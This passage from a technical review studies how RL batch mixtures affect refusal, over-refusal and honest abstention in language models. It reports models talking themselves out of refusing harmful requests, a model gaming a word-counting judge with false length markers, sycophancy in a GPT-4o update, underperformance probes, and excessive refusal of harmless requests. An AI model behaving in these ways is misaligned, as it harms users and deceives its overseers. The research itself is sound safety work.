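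The KL penalty doesn't make up for this because, like the reward, it is computed only on the training prompts. In a run on mathematics alone, the objective has no term for harmful requests, so the theory doesn't predict whether training will preserve or destroy refusal.

When success and safety are related, Cho and colleagues give a worst-case limit on the change in safety, $\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi^*\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$, where $\chi^2$ measures how far the best policy is from the reference. This limit is too loose to be useful at the settings they used. With $\beta$ at 0.0001 for the 7B models and 0.001 for the 32B model, the weights $w_x(r)$ are so extreme that the best policy keeps almost only successful paths. If each path either always succeeds or always fails, and the reference model succeeds with probability $p$, then $\chi^2$ is about $1/p-1$. At $p=0.5$ the limit is 1, which allows safety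 to change by 100 percentage points.

### Models that reason their way out of refusing

In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) report a much larger loss of refusal. They gave nine open-weight reasoning models the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark, had GPT-5 grade each answer from 1 to 5, and counted any score above 1 as harmful. Before reasoning training, the models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time. Afterwards, they did so 60% to 95% of the time, although the training data was ordinary mathematics, science and code.

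Only some of this is evidence about RL. Five of the nine models learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning alone, and the training of a sixth is unknown. Phi-4-mini-reasoning went through both kinds of training. The paper lists NVIDIA's Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B as an RL model, but NVIDIA started from a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model that had already had supervised reasoning training. Yong and Bach compared Nemotron with the model from before both stages. The remaining model, UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL, learned from 47,000 mathematics problems by RL. The paper lists its starting point only as Qwen3. If the developers began with the raw pretrained version instead of the chat version, the model already lacked some of the missing refusal before RL.

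So Yong and Bach's findings differ from those of Cho and colleagues less than it seems. The supervised model s1.1-32B did badly in both studies, and the only evidence for severe damage from RL alone comes from one model with an uncertain starting point. The two studies also graded answers differently. Yong and Bach counted an answer as harmful if it contained a single useful detail, while Cho and colleagues used a yes-or-no classifier that ignores vague or very short answers.

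In many of the harmful cases, the model's written reasoning first identified the request as harmful or illegal. The model then added an innocent explanation that nobody had given, such as that the user might be a researcher or the question might be hypothetical, and went on to help. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, and they found it in 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model. When they asked three of the models whether each request was safe, the models labelled 95% to 99% of the requests unsafe, so evidently these models could still recognize harm but had stopped acting on it.

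To test whether the excuses cause the failure, Yong and Bach measured the internal activity of s1.1-7B, a supervised model, along two directions, one associated with complying and one with perceiving harm. A self-jailbreaking sentence raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the perceived-harm score by 2.9. When they had the model rewrite the sentence until it contained no excuse, both changes were close to zero. When they instead kept the excuse and raised the perceived-harm score after it, many of the refusals returned.

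If the model can still identify what is harmful, a few safety examples might be enough to restore refusal, and in supervised training they were. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B from its starting model on the same 1,000 reasoning examples plus 50 safety examples, just under 5% of the mix. The new model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and kept its accuracy in mathematics and science. About 37% of its safe responses still contained a self-jailbreaking sentence, so it had mostly learned to refuse despite such sentences. A safety reward that grades only the final answer, as many do, would score those responses as highly as safe responses without such a sentence.

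### Varying the harmful share in an RL batch

In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used RL to train separate models with harmful requests making up 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the prompts. Half of the remaining prompts were ordinary instructions, and the other half were harmless requests that look alarming. Their recipe, TARS, first trains Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct lightly on about 3,600 responses from DeepSeek-R1 to harmful requests. It then runs GRPO for three passes over 2,000 prompts, with eight rollouts per prompt and a KL weight of 0.001. The batch contained no mathematics or code with checked answers, so the experiment measures how refusing and answering compete, but not the other effects of mixing in capability training.

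Harmful and harmless requests had separate rewards. On a harmful request, a moderation model scored the final answer for several types of harm. The reward was 1 if the highest score was below 0.1, and otherwise 1 minus that score. On a harmless request, a preference model scored how well the answer did the task, and a formula mapped that score to between 0 and 1. In both cases, the reward was 0 if the model failed to mark off its reasoning properly.

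Kim and colleagues measured safety as the proportion of attacks the model resisted, averaged over four methods for getting a model to answer 400 harmful requests. They measured over-refusal on the harmless requests in XSTest, a benchmark of questions that sound dangerous. As the share of harmful prompts in training rose from 10% through 30%, 50% and 70% to 90%, the models became safer, refused more harmless requests, and reasoned at less length. The model trained with 50% harmful prompts resisted about 94% of attacks by PAIR, in which another model keeps rewording a request to get an answer. The total stayed at 2,000 prompts, so each increase in harmful prompts also removed harmless ones, and the results can't separate the two effects.

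Kim and colleagues also used the same prompts and the same five shares for supervised fine-tuning and for DPO, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse responses. The share made little difference to safety under either method. This may be partly because a supervised example fixes the response in advance, whereas RL lets the model move towards whatever behaviour the rewards favour overall. A share that works in supervised training may not work in RL, even with the same prompts.

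When Kim and colleagues trained on harmful prompts alone, the reward soon reached its maximum and the responses became very short. The safety reward gives the maximum score to any harmless answer, including a refusal, an irrelevant remark or an empty response. The resulting model refused to explain how to shoot a goal in football, while a model whose training prompts were half harmless answered at length. If the warm-up data included examples with empty reasoning, the model learned to skip its reasoning.

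The failure appeared with no other prompts in the batch, so the reward caused it, and adding harmless prompts corrected it. Kim and colleagues also tried to fix the reward directly by applying the preference model to the harmful prompts too. This gave nearly the same trade-off between safety and over-refusal but over a narrower range, so they kept the mixture.

Two other choices affected the results even when the harmful share stayed the same. Replacing the alarming-looking requests with ordinary ones increased over-refusal, most clearly at harmful shares of 50% and above. A heavier warm-up, with twice as many passes and a learning rate about three times as high, made the final trade-off worse because the model tried a smaller variety of responses during RL, which again led to a shortage of mixed groups.

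### One per cent of safety data can help or hurt

Most experiments on how much safety data to add use supervised fine-tuning, so they are weaker evidence about a shared RL batch. One reason is that the share of safety data mattered so little in the supervised runs by Kim and colleagues. Another is that supervised safety examples keep contributing to training after the model has learned to refuse, whereas RL prompts mostly do not. Supervised experiments can still show how much depends on factors other than the share.

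Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, fine-tuned three chat models on seven tasks, one task at a time, and held the share of safety data at one example per 100 task examples. They drew the safety examples from one of two public collections, Aegis or BeaverTails, either at random or with their own method, DataRx. They then measured how often each model gave unsafe answers to harmful requests from three benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers, averaged over the seven tasks.

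| Model | No safety data | Aegis, random | Aegis, DataRx | BeaverTails, random | BeaverTails, DataRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 20.2 | 7.5 | 4.3 | 59.2 | 13.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.1 | 13.8 | 4.6 | 50.1 | 12.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 78.8 | 37.8 | 30.0 | 88.3 | 62.4 |

Adding 1% of random examples from Aegis made every model safer, but adding 1% from BeaverTails made every model much less safe than adding nothing, apparently because BeaverTails pairs some harmful requests with responses that aren't refusals. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the supposedly safe response starts to explain how to get a friend to eat an insect, although the model had refused that request before training.

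DataRx ranks each candidate example by how much more strongly its reference response expresses refusal than the model's own current response, as measured from the model's internal activity. It uses only examples whose reference response is a refusal, and that filter probably accounts for a good part of the improvement on BeaverTails. Another method with the same filter, which simply spreads its selections across categories of harm, cut the rate for Llama3 from 59.2% to 27.9%.

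In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues used the same one-sentence refusal in every example and varied only the requests. In all three models, training on requests the model had been answering unsafely protected it better than training on requests it already refused. An RL run automatically selects for similar requests, as long as the model sometimes refuses them.

The effect of the safety examples also depended on the task, and a share that worked well for one could be far too small for another. With the same 1% from Aegis, Llama3's rate of unsafe answers fell from 16.5% to 1.8% when the task was WinoGrande, a test of common sense, but only from 28.5% to 21.8% when it was code generation. For Mistral, fine-tuning on code with the Aegis examples left the rate at 81%, barely below the 82% without them.

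Zhang and colleagues also varied the share of safety data for one task, grade-school mathematics. Safety got worse as the share of random BeaverTails examples rose. With Aegis, a small amount brought most of the benefit, and adding more sometimes raised the rate of unsafe answers again. They suggest that the model overfits to the few kinds of risk in the selected examples. Where extra safety data helped, over-refusal generally rose too.

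### A scan from the other end of the range

In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) started from the opposite problem, a model that had learned to refuse too much. Their model has 1.7 billion parameters and speaks Brazilian Portuguese. For supervised safety training, they used 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers to harmless requests, then added general instruction data until it made up between 10% and 60% of the mix.

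| General data | Harmful requests handled safely, of 16 | Harmless requests refused, of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 11 |
| 30% | 16 | 5 |
| 40% | 15 | 3 |
| 50% | 14 | 2 |
| 60% | 15 | 4 |

Only the fall in over-refusal between 10% and 50% is large enough to take seriously. Menezes and colleagues recommend 40%, but the results at 40% and 50% differ by one request on each test, and the apparent rise in over-refusal at 60% comes from two requests. They trained one model per setting and say they can't distinguish a real rise from noise with this sample.

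The number of refusals and helpful answers stayed fixed, so raising the share of general data from 10% to 60% also increased the amount of training, from about 2,000 examples to about 4,500. Refusals made up about three-quarters of the mix at 10% general data and still about a third at 60%. Mixed RL runs such as the one for Beam, with 5% safety tasks, fall far below that range.

Two earlier versions of the same model show how much the other examples matter. Both were trained on about 48% general data and the same number of refusals. The first was trained with 145 helpful answers and refused 8 of the 34 harmless requests. Menezes and colleagues raised the number of helpful answers to 280 for the second, mostly by repeating good replies to people in a crisis, and over-refusal fell to 4 of 34. The numbers are again small, but this drop of four requests came with almost no change in the share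 of general data, while the scan showed a drop of only three between 30% and 50% general data. On larger tests, the second version handled 97.2% of 218 harmful requests safely and refused 9.2% of 184 harmless ones.

### Why refusing spreads to harmless requests

In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) investigated why safety and over-refusal rise together. They fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, which again made up about 5% of the data. The two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, learned to refuse more than 90% of harmful requests, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion, about 75%. Over-refusal of harmless requests that look alarming exceeded 20%. The smallest model's probability of refusing even an ordinary question about hurricanes temporarily rose to about 10% during training.

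Suppose the model takes one training step on a harmful request $x$ with a refusal as the target. According to Lu and colleagues, the probability of refusing another request $x'$ then changes roughly in proportion to a similarity,

$$\Delta P(\text{refuse}\mid x')\propto K(x',x),$$

where $K$ compares the gradients of the model's outputs on the two requests. It is large when a change to the weights that affects one output also affects the other. They measured it for the first word of the response, which largely decides whether a refusal follows. Between harmful and alarming-looking requests, $K$ was high from the start and stayed high throughout training.

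This similarity lets a thousand examples of harmful requests teach refusal in general, but it also spreads refusal to harmless requests. RL would reward opposite behaviour on harmful and harmless requests, so a high $K$ between them would produce a gradient conflict within the safety data, even with no mathematics in the batch.

Lu and colleagues try to lower $K$ before safety training begins. They first train only the model's lower layers to represent harmful and alarming-looking requests differently, then teach refusal as usual. They report less over-refusal at similar safety. Part of that evidence is compromised because the 250 alarming-looking requests used in the first stage come from XSTest, one of their five tests of over-refusal.

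### No percentage carries over from one run to another

The link between the two kinds of request lets us estimate how the right share depends on the starting model. Suppose refusing is a single tendency that rises and falls equally on harmful and harmless requests. Training on harmful prompts pushes it up, and training on harmless ones pushes it down. Under group normalization with eight rollouts, the average push from one prompt is about 0.46 if the model handles it correctly half the time, and 0.21 if it does so 90% of the time. The same estimate applies to refusals that drift during mathematics training.

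Take a model that handles half of its harmful requests correctly and 90% of its harmless ones. If harmful requests make up a share $h$ of the safety prompts, the pushes balance when

$$0.46\,h=0.21\,(1-h),$$

which gives $h\approx31\%$. For a model with the opposite habits, right on 90% of harmful requests and half of harmless ones, the balance is at 69%. An even split would therefore make the first model refuse more and the second refuse less. Both changes are improvements, but they go in opposite directions, and the balance moves again as soon as training changes the success rates. The estimate ignores differences in gradient length, which could shift it a good deal further.

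The published percentages are also shares of different things. Kim and colleagues' 50% is the share of harmful requests in a batch made up entirely of chat requests. Yong and Bach's 5% is the share of safety examples among reasoning examples. Menezes and colleagues report the share of general data, with refusals making up most of the rest. None of the three experiments varied the share of safety prompts in an RL batch of mostly mathematics or code, which is what a developer of a mixed run has to choose.

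In the running example, with 90 mathematics prompts, five harmful requests and five harmless ones that look alarming, harmful requests make up 5% of the batch and 50% of the safety prompts. A developer who wants to raise them to 10% of the batch can replace either five mathematics prompts or all five harmless requests. Replacing mathematics prompts keeps the reward for answering harmless requests that look alarming, while replacing the harmless requests removes it. The 90 mathematics prompts may do little to make up for that loss, because they contain no alarming-looking requests for the model to wrongly refuse.

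## What happens to honesty when most of the batch rewards answering?

Mathematics batches affect honesty more directly than they affect refusal. They contain few requests that a model should refuse, but the model can answer "I don't know" to any problem, and the usual reward gives no credit for that answer.

### One group of answers

Suppose the model writes eight responses to a solvable problem. Three are right, three are wrong, and two say "I don't know". A right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, so the group's mean is 0.375 and its standard deviation is 0.48. GRPO gives each right answer an advantage of +1.29, while each wrong answer and each "I don't know" gets −0.77. The six answers have an average advantage of +0.26, so the update shifts the model from abstaining towards answering, even though half of its answers were wrong.

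If none of the eight responses is right, the group has no reward gradient, so problems the model can't solve don't teach it to abstain, even though abstaining would be the honest response. No group pushes the model towards abstention, but groups without a right answer don't push against it either. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) therefore slightly overstates the effect when it argues that this kind of reward selects against declining across the whole training distribution.

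The calculation uses only the rewards from one prompt's group, so the effect doesn't depend on batch normalization. The model's tendency to answer spreads to other prompts through the shared weights. In *KARL*, GRPO with this two-level reward on factual questions reduced abstention from 6.0% to zero in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 32.5% to zero in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Both models also stopped abstaining on three question sets outside the training data.

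Honesty prompts in the same batch push the other way. For a rough idea of how many it takes, suppose the model can't tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones and abstains on both with probability $a$. A share $u$ of the prompts is unsolvable and gives 1 for abstaining. On the rest, the model is right with probability $p$ when it answers. The average reward is $ua+(1-u)(1-a)p$, and a plain policy gradient moves the log-odds of abstaining in proportion to

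$$a(1-a)\,\big[u-(1-u)\,p\big].$$

Abstention grows only if $u$, the unsolvable share of the batch, is greater than $p/(1+p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of solvable problems the model solves. If the model solves half of the solvable problems, more than a third of the batch must be unsolvable for abstention to grow. If only 10% of the batch is unsolvable, abstention grows only if the model solves fewer than about 11% of the solvable problems. A model that can tell which problems are unsolvable needs a much smaller share of them, because it can abstain more on those and less on the solvable ones.

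The factor $a(1-a)$ is close to zero when the model almost never abstains, so even a favourable mix restores abstention slowly. *KARL* reports a case where it never recovered. The first stage of training used only the two-level reward. The second stage rewarded abstention whenever none of the sampled answers was right, but the model no longer sampled any abstentions, and its abstention rate stayed at zero. When a quarter of the first-stage data kept the reward for abstaining, the final model abstained on 47% of questions.

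### The hallucination tax

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured this loss in mathematics RL and tried to prevent it with unsolvable problems. They trained two base models (Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B) and two instruction-tuned models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) on about 40,000 competition problems. Each run took 200 steps of PPO with 1,024 prompts per batch and one rollout per prompt.

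PPO works in nearly the same way with a single rollout, except that it compares the reward to a second model's prediction rather than to the rewards of a group. If that model predicts a reward of 0.4 on a solvable problem, an "I don't know" that earns 0 gets an advantage of about −0.4.

On solvable problems, a right answer earned a reward of 1, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" earned 0. On unsolvable problems, only "I don't know" earned 1. Every prompt ended with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

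Shi and colleagues made the unsolvable problems by having OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite solvable ones. It could delete a key fact, make one ambiguous, add an impossible condition, ask about something not in the problem, or remove the question. It could also decline to rewrite a problem. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 300 and judged about 87% of o3-mini's rewrites to be good, though their agreement was only moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.52). Some of the other 13% may still have been solvable, in which case training wrongly rewarded abstaining on them.

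Without unsolvable problems in training, all four models abstained less after RL. On a set of unsolvable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate fell from 30% to 8%, and the other three models ended at 0% or 1%. The models already abstained rarely before RL, averaging between 0% and 20% across three test sets.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unsolvable ones. The table compares models trained without and with this change, in percent. SUM is their own set of unsolvable math problems, and SelfAware contains factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens live. Accuracy is an unweighted average over five sets of solvable math problems.

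| Model | Abstains on SUM | Abstains on SelfAware | Accuracy on solvable problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 73 | 1 → 94 | 52.8 → 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2 → 90 | 9 → 99 | 53.4 → 49.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 75 | 1 → 70 | 33.8 → 31.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 1 | 16 → 35 | 49.4 → 47.2 |

The three larger models learned to abstain and lost 2 to 4 points of accuracy. The largest drops, up to 10 points, came on a test with only 40 problems. The smallest model lost about as much accuracy but hardly learned to abstain on mathematics.

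They also tried shares of 1%, 30% and 50%. A 1% share had almost no effect. At 30%, the smallest model abstained on about 90% of unanswerable questions, averaged over the three sets, and Qwen2.5-7B on about 95%. At 50%, the smallest model reached 95% and Llama 98%.

Accuracy fell further when half the problems were unsolvable. Compared with having no unsolvable problems, it dropped from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama. The smallest model's accuracy stayed near 49% with up to 30% unsolvable problems and fell to 43% with half, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed between 50% and 53% at every share.

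The smallest model's jump between 10% and 30% matches the formula's prediction for a model that can't at first tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones. At 10%, abstention grows only if the model solves fewer than 11% of the solvable training problems, and at 30% only if it solves fewer than 43%. Its success rate on competition problems could easily lie between those values. It must have learned to tell the problems apart later, since it kept its accuracy when the share was 30%. The larger models probably solved well over 11%, so they must have learned the difference fairly early to learn abstention from a 10% share.

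*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence that RL reduces abstention. It tested successive checkpoints of Tülu 3, an open model, on 20 datasets and found that the RLVR stage lowered abstention on questions that call for it. The paper's better-known result, a 24% average drop in abstention in reasoning models, is weak evidence about RL because it comes from two models that learned to reason through supervised training. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but often fail to abstain when it isn't. This fits a suppressed habit of abstaining better than a lack of knowledge about which problems are solvable.

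### Can the model tell which questions to give up on?

With a 10% share, the two 7B Qwen models trained by Shi and colleagues still solved 85% and 88% of grade-school math problems, so they abstained on at most 15% and 12% of them, respectively.

The factual test doesn't check whether a model still answers questions that have answers. Shi and colleagues used only the 1,032 unanswerable questions in SelfAware, so a model that said "I don't know" to every factual question would score 100%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 99%, but they didn't test whether it could distinguish these questions from the dataset's 2,337 answerable ones. Their conclusion that the models had learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge goes beyond this evidence.

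The reason accuracy fell is also unclear. The unsolvable problems replaced solvable ones, so at a 50% share the models had half as much ordinary mathematics to learn from. They may have become worse at mathematics, or they may have abstained on problems they could have solved. Shi and colleagues don't report how often that happened.

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct first on worked examples and then with GRPO on problems from the same training data, about 30% of them unsolvable. On a test covering several subjects, the model abstained on 68.1% of unanswerable questions, but also on 20.4% of answerable ones. A version trained without unanswerable examples abstained on only 4.4% of unanswerable questions and 0.5% of answerable ones. Its accuracy on answerable questions was 67.5%, compared with 57.2% for the full method.

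The extra abstentions on answerable questions were only a little better than random. If the second version had abstained on a random 20.4% of these questions, its accuracy would have fallen by about 13.5 points instead of 10.3.

Those figures come from a reward that subtracted 1 for abstaining on a solvable problem. Without that penalty, as in the reward used by Shi and colleagues, the model abstained on 36.2% of answerable questions and its accuracy fell to 46.1%. A penalty of 0.5 recovered nearly all the accuracy.

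Wang, Yang and colleagues were more optimistic in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (December 2025). They describe teaching a model to refuse unanswerable questions as straightforward and harmless to other tasks. They trained MiMo-7B-RL and Qwen3-4B with a variant of GRPO on mathematics, trivia and questions that call for long answers. A quarter of the mathematics problems were unsolvable. For short answers, the reward was 1 for a match with the reference, 0.1 for "I don't know", 0 for a wrong answer, and −0.2 for a response in the wrong format.

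In the runs that graded only final answers, abstention on Shi and colleagues' unsolvable math problems rose from 41% to 82% for MiMo and from 5.5% to 78% for Qwen3. Qwen3's accuracy on trivia also rose, from 34% to 41%, while its wrong answers fell from 66% to 19%. It had evidently learned to abstain on some questions but not all.

There is weaker evidence that training on unsolvable problems does no harm. MiMo's score on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 49.2% to 66.6%, but Qwen3's fell from 62.5% to 55.0%. Wang and colleagues attribute Qwen3's decline to the quality of their data. They may be right, but every run included unsolvable problems, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of those problems from that of the other data.

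Wang and colleagues' models also depended on an instruction to abstain. In one experiment, half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When the researchers removed this instruction from the test prompts, abstention on unanswerable questions fell to zero. The model may never have said "I don't know" during training without the instruction, which would have left no such answers to reinforce. Shi and colleagues included a similar instruction in every prompt, so their high abstention rates may not carry over to ordinary conversation, where users rarely include one.

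### Hard questions can silence easy ones

Rewards that penalize wrong answers can cause the opposite kind of interference. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mix of easy and hard factual questions. Right answers earned 1, abstentions earned 0, and wrong answers earned a penalty large enough that answering everything would lose points on average. Their algorithm subtracts a mean reward from each prompt's rewards but doesn't divide by a standard deviation, so standard-deviation normalization couldn't have caused the result.

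Che and colleagues tracked 500 held-out easy questions, and the model got 94–97% of them right throughout training when forced to answer. Yet its median probability of choosing to answer one fell from nearly 1 to below 0.01 within ten steps in all three runs. When they repeated the runs without the reward signal from the hard questions, keeping everything else the same, including the KL penalty, the median stayed at 1. This is unusually clear evidence that one kind of prompt can change how the model responds to another kind it has already mastered.

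The KL penalty did not prevent the collapse, and the mathematics shows why. If $q$ is the probability of answering, $v$ its log-odds and $v_0$ the log-odds in the reference model, the penalty pulls $v$ back with a force of

$$\beta\,q(1-q)\,(v_0-v).$$

This force approaches zero as $q$ does, and the reward's push contains the same factor. The formula for abstention also contains it, so in a run dominated by mathematics, a KL penalty would do little to restore an "I don't know" that has become very rare. Recovery is possible but can be slow. One 7B model collapsed by the tenth step and started answering again only after more than 6,000 steps.

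Che and colleagues built their mixture to meet the conditions of their theory. The first token of each response determined whether the model answered or abstained. They did not test abstentions written in free text.

Group normalization magnifies small differences in reward, so even a tiny reward for abstaining can have a large effect. If four of eight responses are wrong and earn 0, and four abstain and earn 0.05, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if abstaining had earned 1. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained search agents using GRPO with a reward of 0.05 for abstaining. A model that had no supervised training on search abstained on 99.9% of test questions. Wang and colleagues avoided such a collapse with a reward of 0.1, perhaps because their groups more often included a right answer.

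Zhang and colleagues also varied the share of unanswerable questions, with no separate reward for abstaining. The same shares had very different effects depending on whether the model had first learned to search from 5,000 supervised examples. All the test questions had answers.

| Unanswerable share | Abstains, no supervised stage | Accuracy | Abstains, after supervised stage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
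| 0% | 0.5 | 47.2 | 0.2 | 54.4 |
| 10% | 6.0 | 48.3 | 0.1 | 54.5 |
| 20% | 29.3 | 42.5 | 0.4 | 55.1 |
| 30% | 52.2 | 30.5 | 1.8 | 55.7 |

The supervised examples probably left the model with so few abstentions to sample that RL had little to reinforce.

Several groups have tried to make the reward depend on which questions the model can answer. Zhang and colleagues give a larger reward for abstaining on questions that an earlier version of the model rarely answered correctly. Among the models with a supervised stage, this raised the share of attempted answers that were correct from 55.9% to 66.2%, while accuracy over all questions fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%. But they also reduce the reward for abstaining when the batch contains too many abstentions. In a batch with safety prompts, the developer would have to exclude refusals of harmful requests from that count, or those refusals would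 lower the reward for honestly abstaining.

Che and colleagues remove abstention from training. The model always answers and reports its confidence, and the developer decides afterwards how much confidence to require. On their mixture, the share of questions answered under that rule rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a fixed penalty teaches only one trade-off between answering and abstaining. Its method trains one model to follow different confidence targets, and the paper reports that the model largely keeps its general capabilities.

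### Several rewards on one response

In all these experiments, the rewarded behaviour differed between prompts in a batch. A developer can also give one response several rewards, which may conflict before the algorithm computes any gradient.

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o of 25 April 2025 made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept sycophancy in check.

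Suppose the original reward scores a candid reply 0.2 higher than a flattering one, and the new reward from user ratings scores the flattering reply 0.3 higher. With equal weights, the flattering reply scores 0.1 higher in total, even if the batch contains only this prompt. Adding more such prompts would only teach flattery faster. OpenAI published no experiment that isolates the new reward, and it says each of the changes had looked beneficial individually.

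*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes another OpenAI project, which trains a model to write a "confession" after its main answer. The confession lists what a good answer should have done and states whether the model's answer did so. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and the confession doesn't affect the main answer's reward. A model that cheated on a programming task therefore loses no reward by admitting it.

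In one experiment, the model had to write sentences of set lengths for a judge that was bad at counting words. The model learned to fool the judge, for example by writing "(12)" after a sentence that did not have 12 words. Over training, the judge became worse at spotting failures in the main answers, but the accuracy of the confessions rose to nearly 100%. Barak and colleagues think this happened because admitting a failure is easier than defending a lie, and easier for the judge to verify. Results on other tests were mixed. In a test of deliberate underperformance, full admissions appeared to become less common, mostly because the model admitted giving wrong answers without stating why.

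The judge doesn't need to know the right answer, so a developer can request confessions on ordinary capability prompts. Adding more math prompts would then also add honesty training instead of diluting it. The gradients for answers and confessions still change the same weights, so separate rewards don't rule out interference between them. A confession also doesn't make the main answer honest. The model can still invent an answer to an unsolvable problem and earn the reward for a good confession, and whoever reads the confession then has to catch the mistake.

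## How can one tell that sharing a batch caused a loss of safety?

Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests before a training run that mixes safety and mathematics prompts, and 92% after it. The mathematics prompts may have weakened refusal by changing the same weights, which would also have happened in separate batches. Or the shared batch may be responsible, for example because the trainer scaled safety rewards by a spread that came mostly from the mathematics rewards. The safety reward could also be faulty, or the drop could be chance. Comparing refusal rates before and after the run can't separate these explanations. No published study appears to have isolated the effect of a shared batch on safety.

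### The starting model and four runs

Suppose the mixed run takes 1,000 steps, each on 90 mathematics prompts and 10 safety prompts. Half of the safety prompts are harmful requests, and half are harmless requests that look alarming. The harmless ones are included because Kim and colleagues found that RL on harmful prompts alone taught the model to refuse everything.

| Model | Batches | Mathematics prompts seen | Safety prompts seen |
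|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | none | 0 | 0 |
| Capability only | 1,000 of 90 | 90,000 | 0 |
| Safety only | 1,000 of 10 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Mixed | 1,000 of 90 + 10 | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| Alternating | 900 of 100 mathematics, 100 of 100 safety | 90,000 | 10,000 |

If the safety-only model is less safe than the starting model, the problem is in the reward or the safety prompts. The capability-only run shows how training on mathematics alone affects refusal. The difference in safety between the safety-only and mixed models is the total loss from adding mathematics. The part of that loss that also appears in the alternating run comes from sharing weights, and the rest comes from sharing a batch.

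With plain gradient steps and a small learning rate, the mixed and alternating runs should end in nearly the same place. The safety gradient has a weight of 0.1 in 1,000 mixed steps and a weight of 1 in 100 alternating steps, which adds up to 100 either way. A large gap would therefore point to something that acts on the batch as a whole, such as batch normalization of advantages, clipping of the total gradient, or averaging over all tokens. (Adam is harder to rule out, because its running averages carry over from mathematics steps to safety steps even when the batches alternate.)

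Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Maco-RL*, compared alternating and mixed batches for RL on four types of agent task, none of them about safety. Both runs started from the same checkpoint and used 256 rollouts per update, either all from one type or split evenly among the four. With alternating batches, the reward on office tasks fell to zero at step 25 and the model began to misuse its tools, while the mixed run stayed stable. However, the model that generated the rollouts received new weights only after an update on each of the four types. An update on office tasks could therefore use rollouts generated before the previous three updates, all on other tasks, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this lag caused the collapse. A safety comparison should sample fresh rollouts before every step. It should also allow that mixing may protect refusal, since every mixed step includes some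 correction from the safety prompts.

### Why the runs can't match in everything

The number of prompts seen equals the number of steps times the batch size, so removing the mathematics prompts means changing the number of steps, the batch size or the number of safety prompts. The safety-only run in the table keeps the 1,000 steps and 10,000 safety prompts but uses a smaller batch. With batches of 100, it would need either a tenth of the steps or ten times as many safety prompts.

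In the smaller, safety-only batch, each safety prompt counts for a tenth of the average gradient instead of a hundredth. Multiplying the loss by 0.1 would correct this under plain gradient steps, but Adam largely cancels a constant factor. The same learning rate can therefore produce much larger safety steps in the safety-only run than in the mixed one. A second safety-only run at a tenth of the learning rate would help check whether this matters. If refusal holds up at both rates but not in the mixed run, step size is unlikely to explain the difference.

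The KL penalty has a similar problem, because even with the same $\beta$ it acts on safety responses alone in one run and mostly on mathematics in the other. Both runs should at least use the same reference model. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared mixed RL on mathematics and chat with training on one after the other, using the same batch size and total steps. But they reset the reference model between stages in the sequential runs and kept it fixed in the mixed run, so the penalty may account for some of the difference in results.

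Training in two long stages can't replace the alternating run, because the order of the stages matters. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) taught models to refuse both harmful requests and questions beyond their knowledge. Teaching safety first substantially reduced general capability, while the reverse order preserved it.

Models can be closely matched in a realistic training pipeline. For *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI trained two models with the same architecture, amount of safety training and other post-training data, changing only the method of safety training.

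### Changing only the normalization

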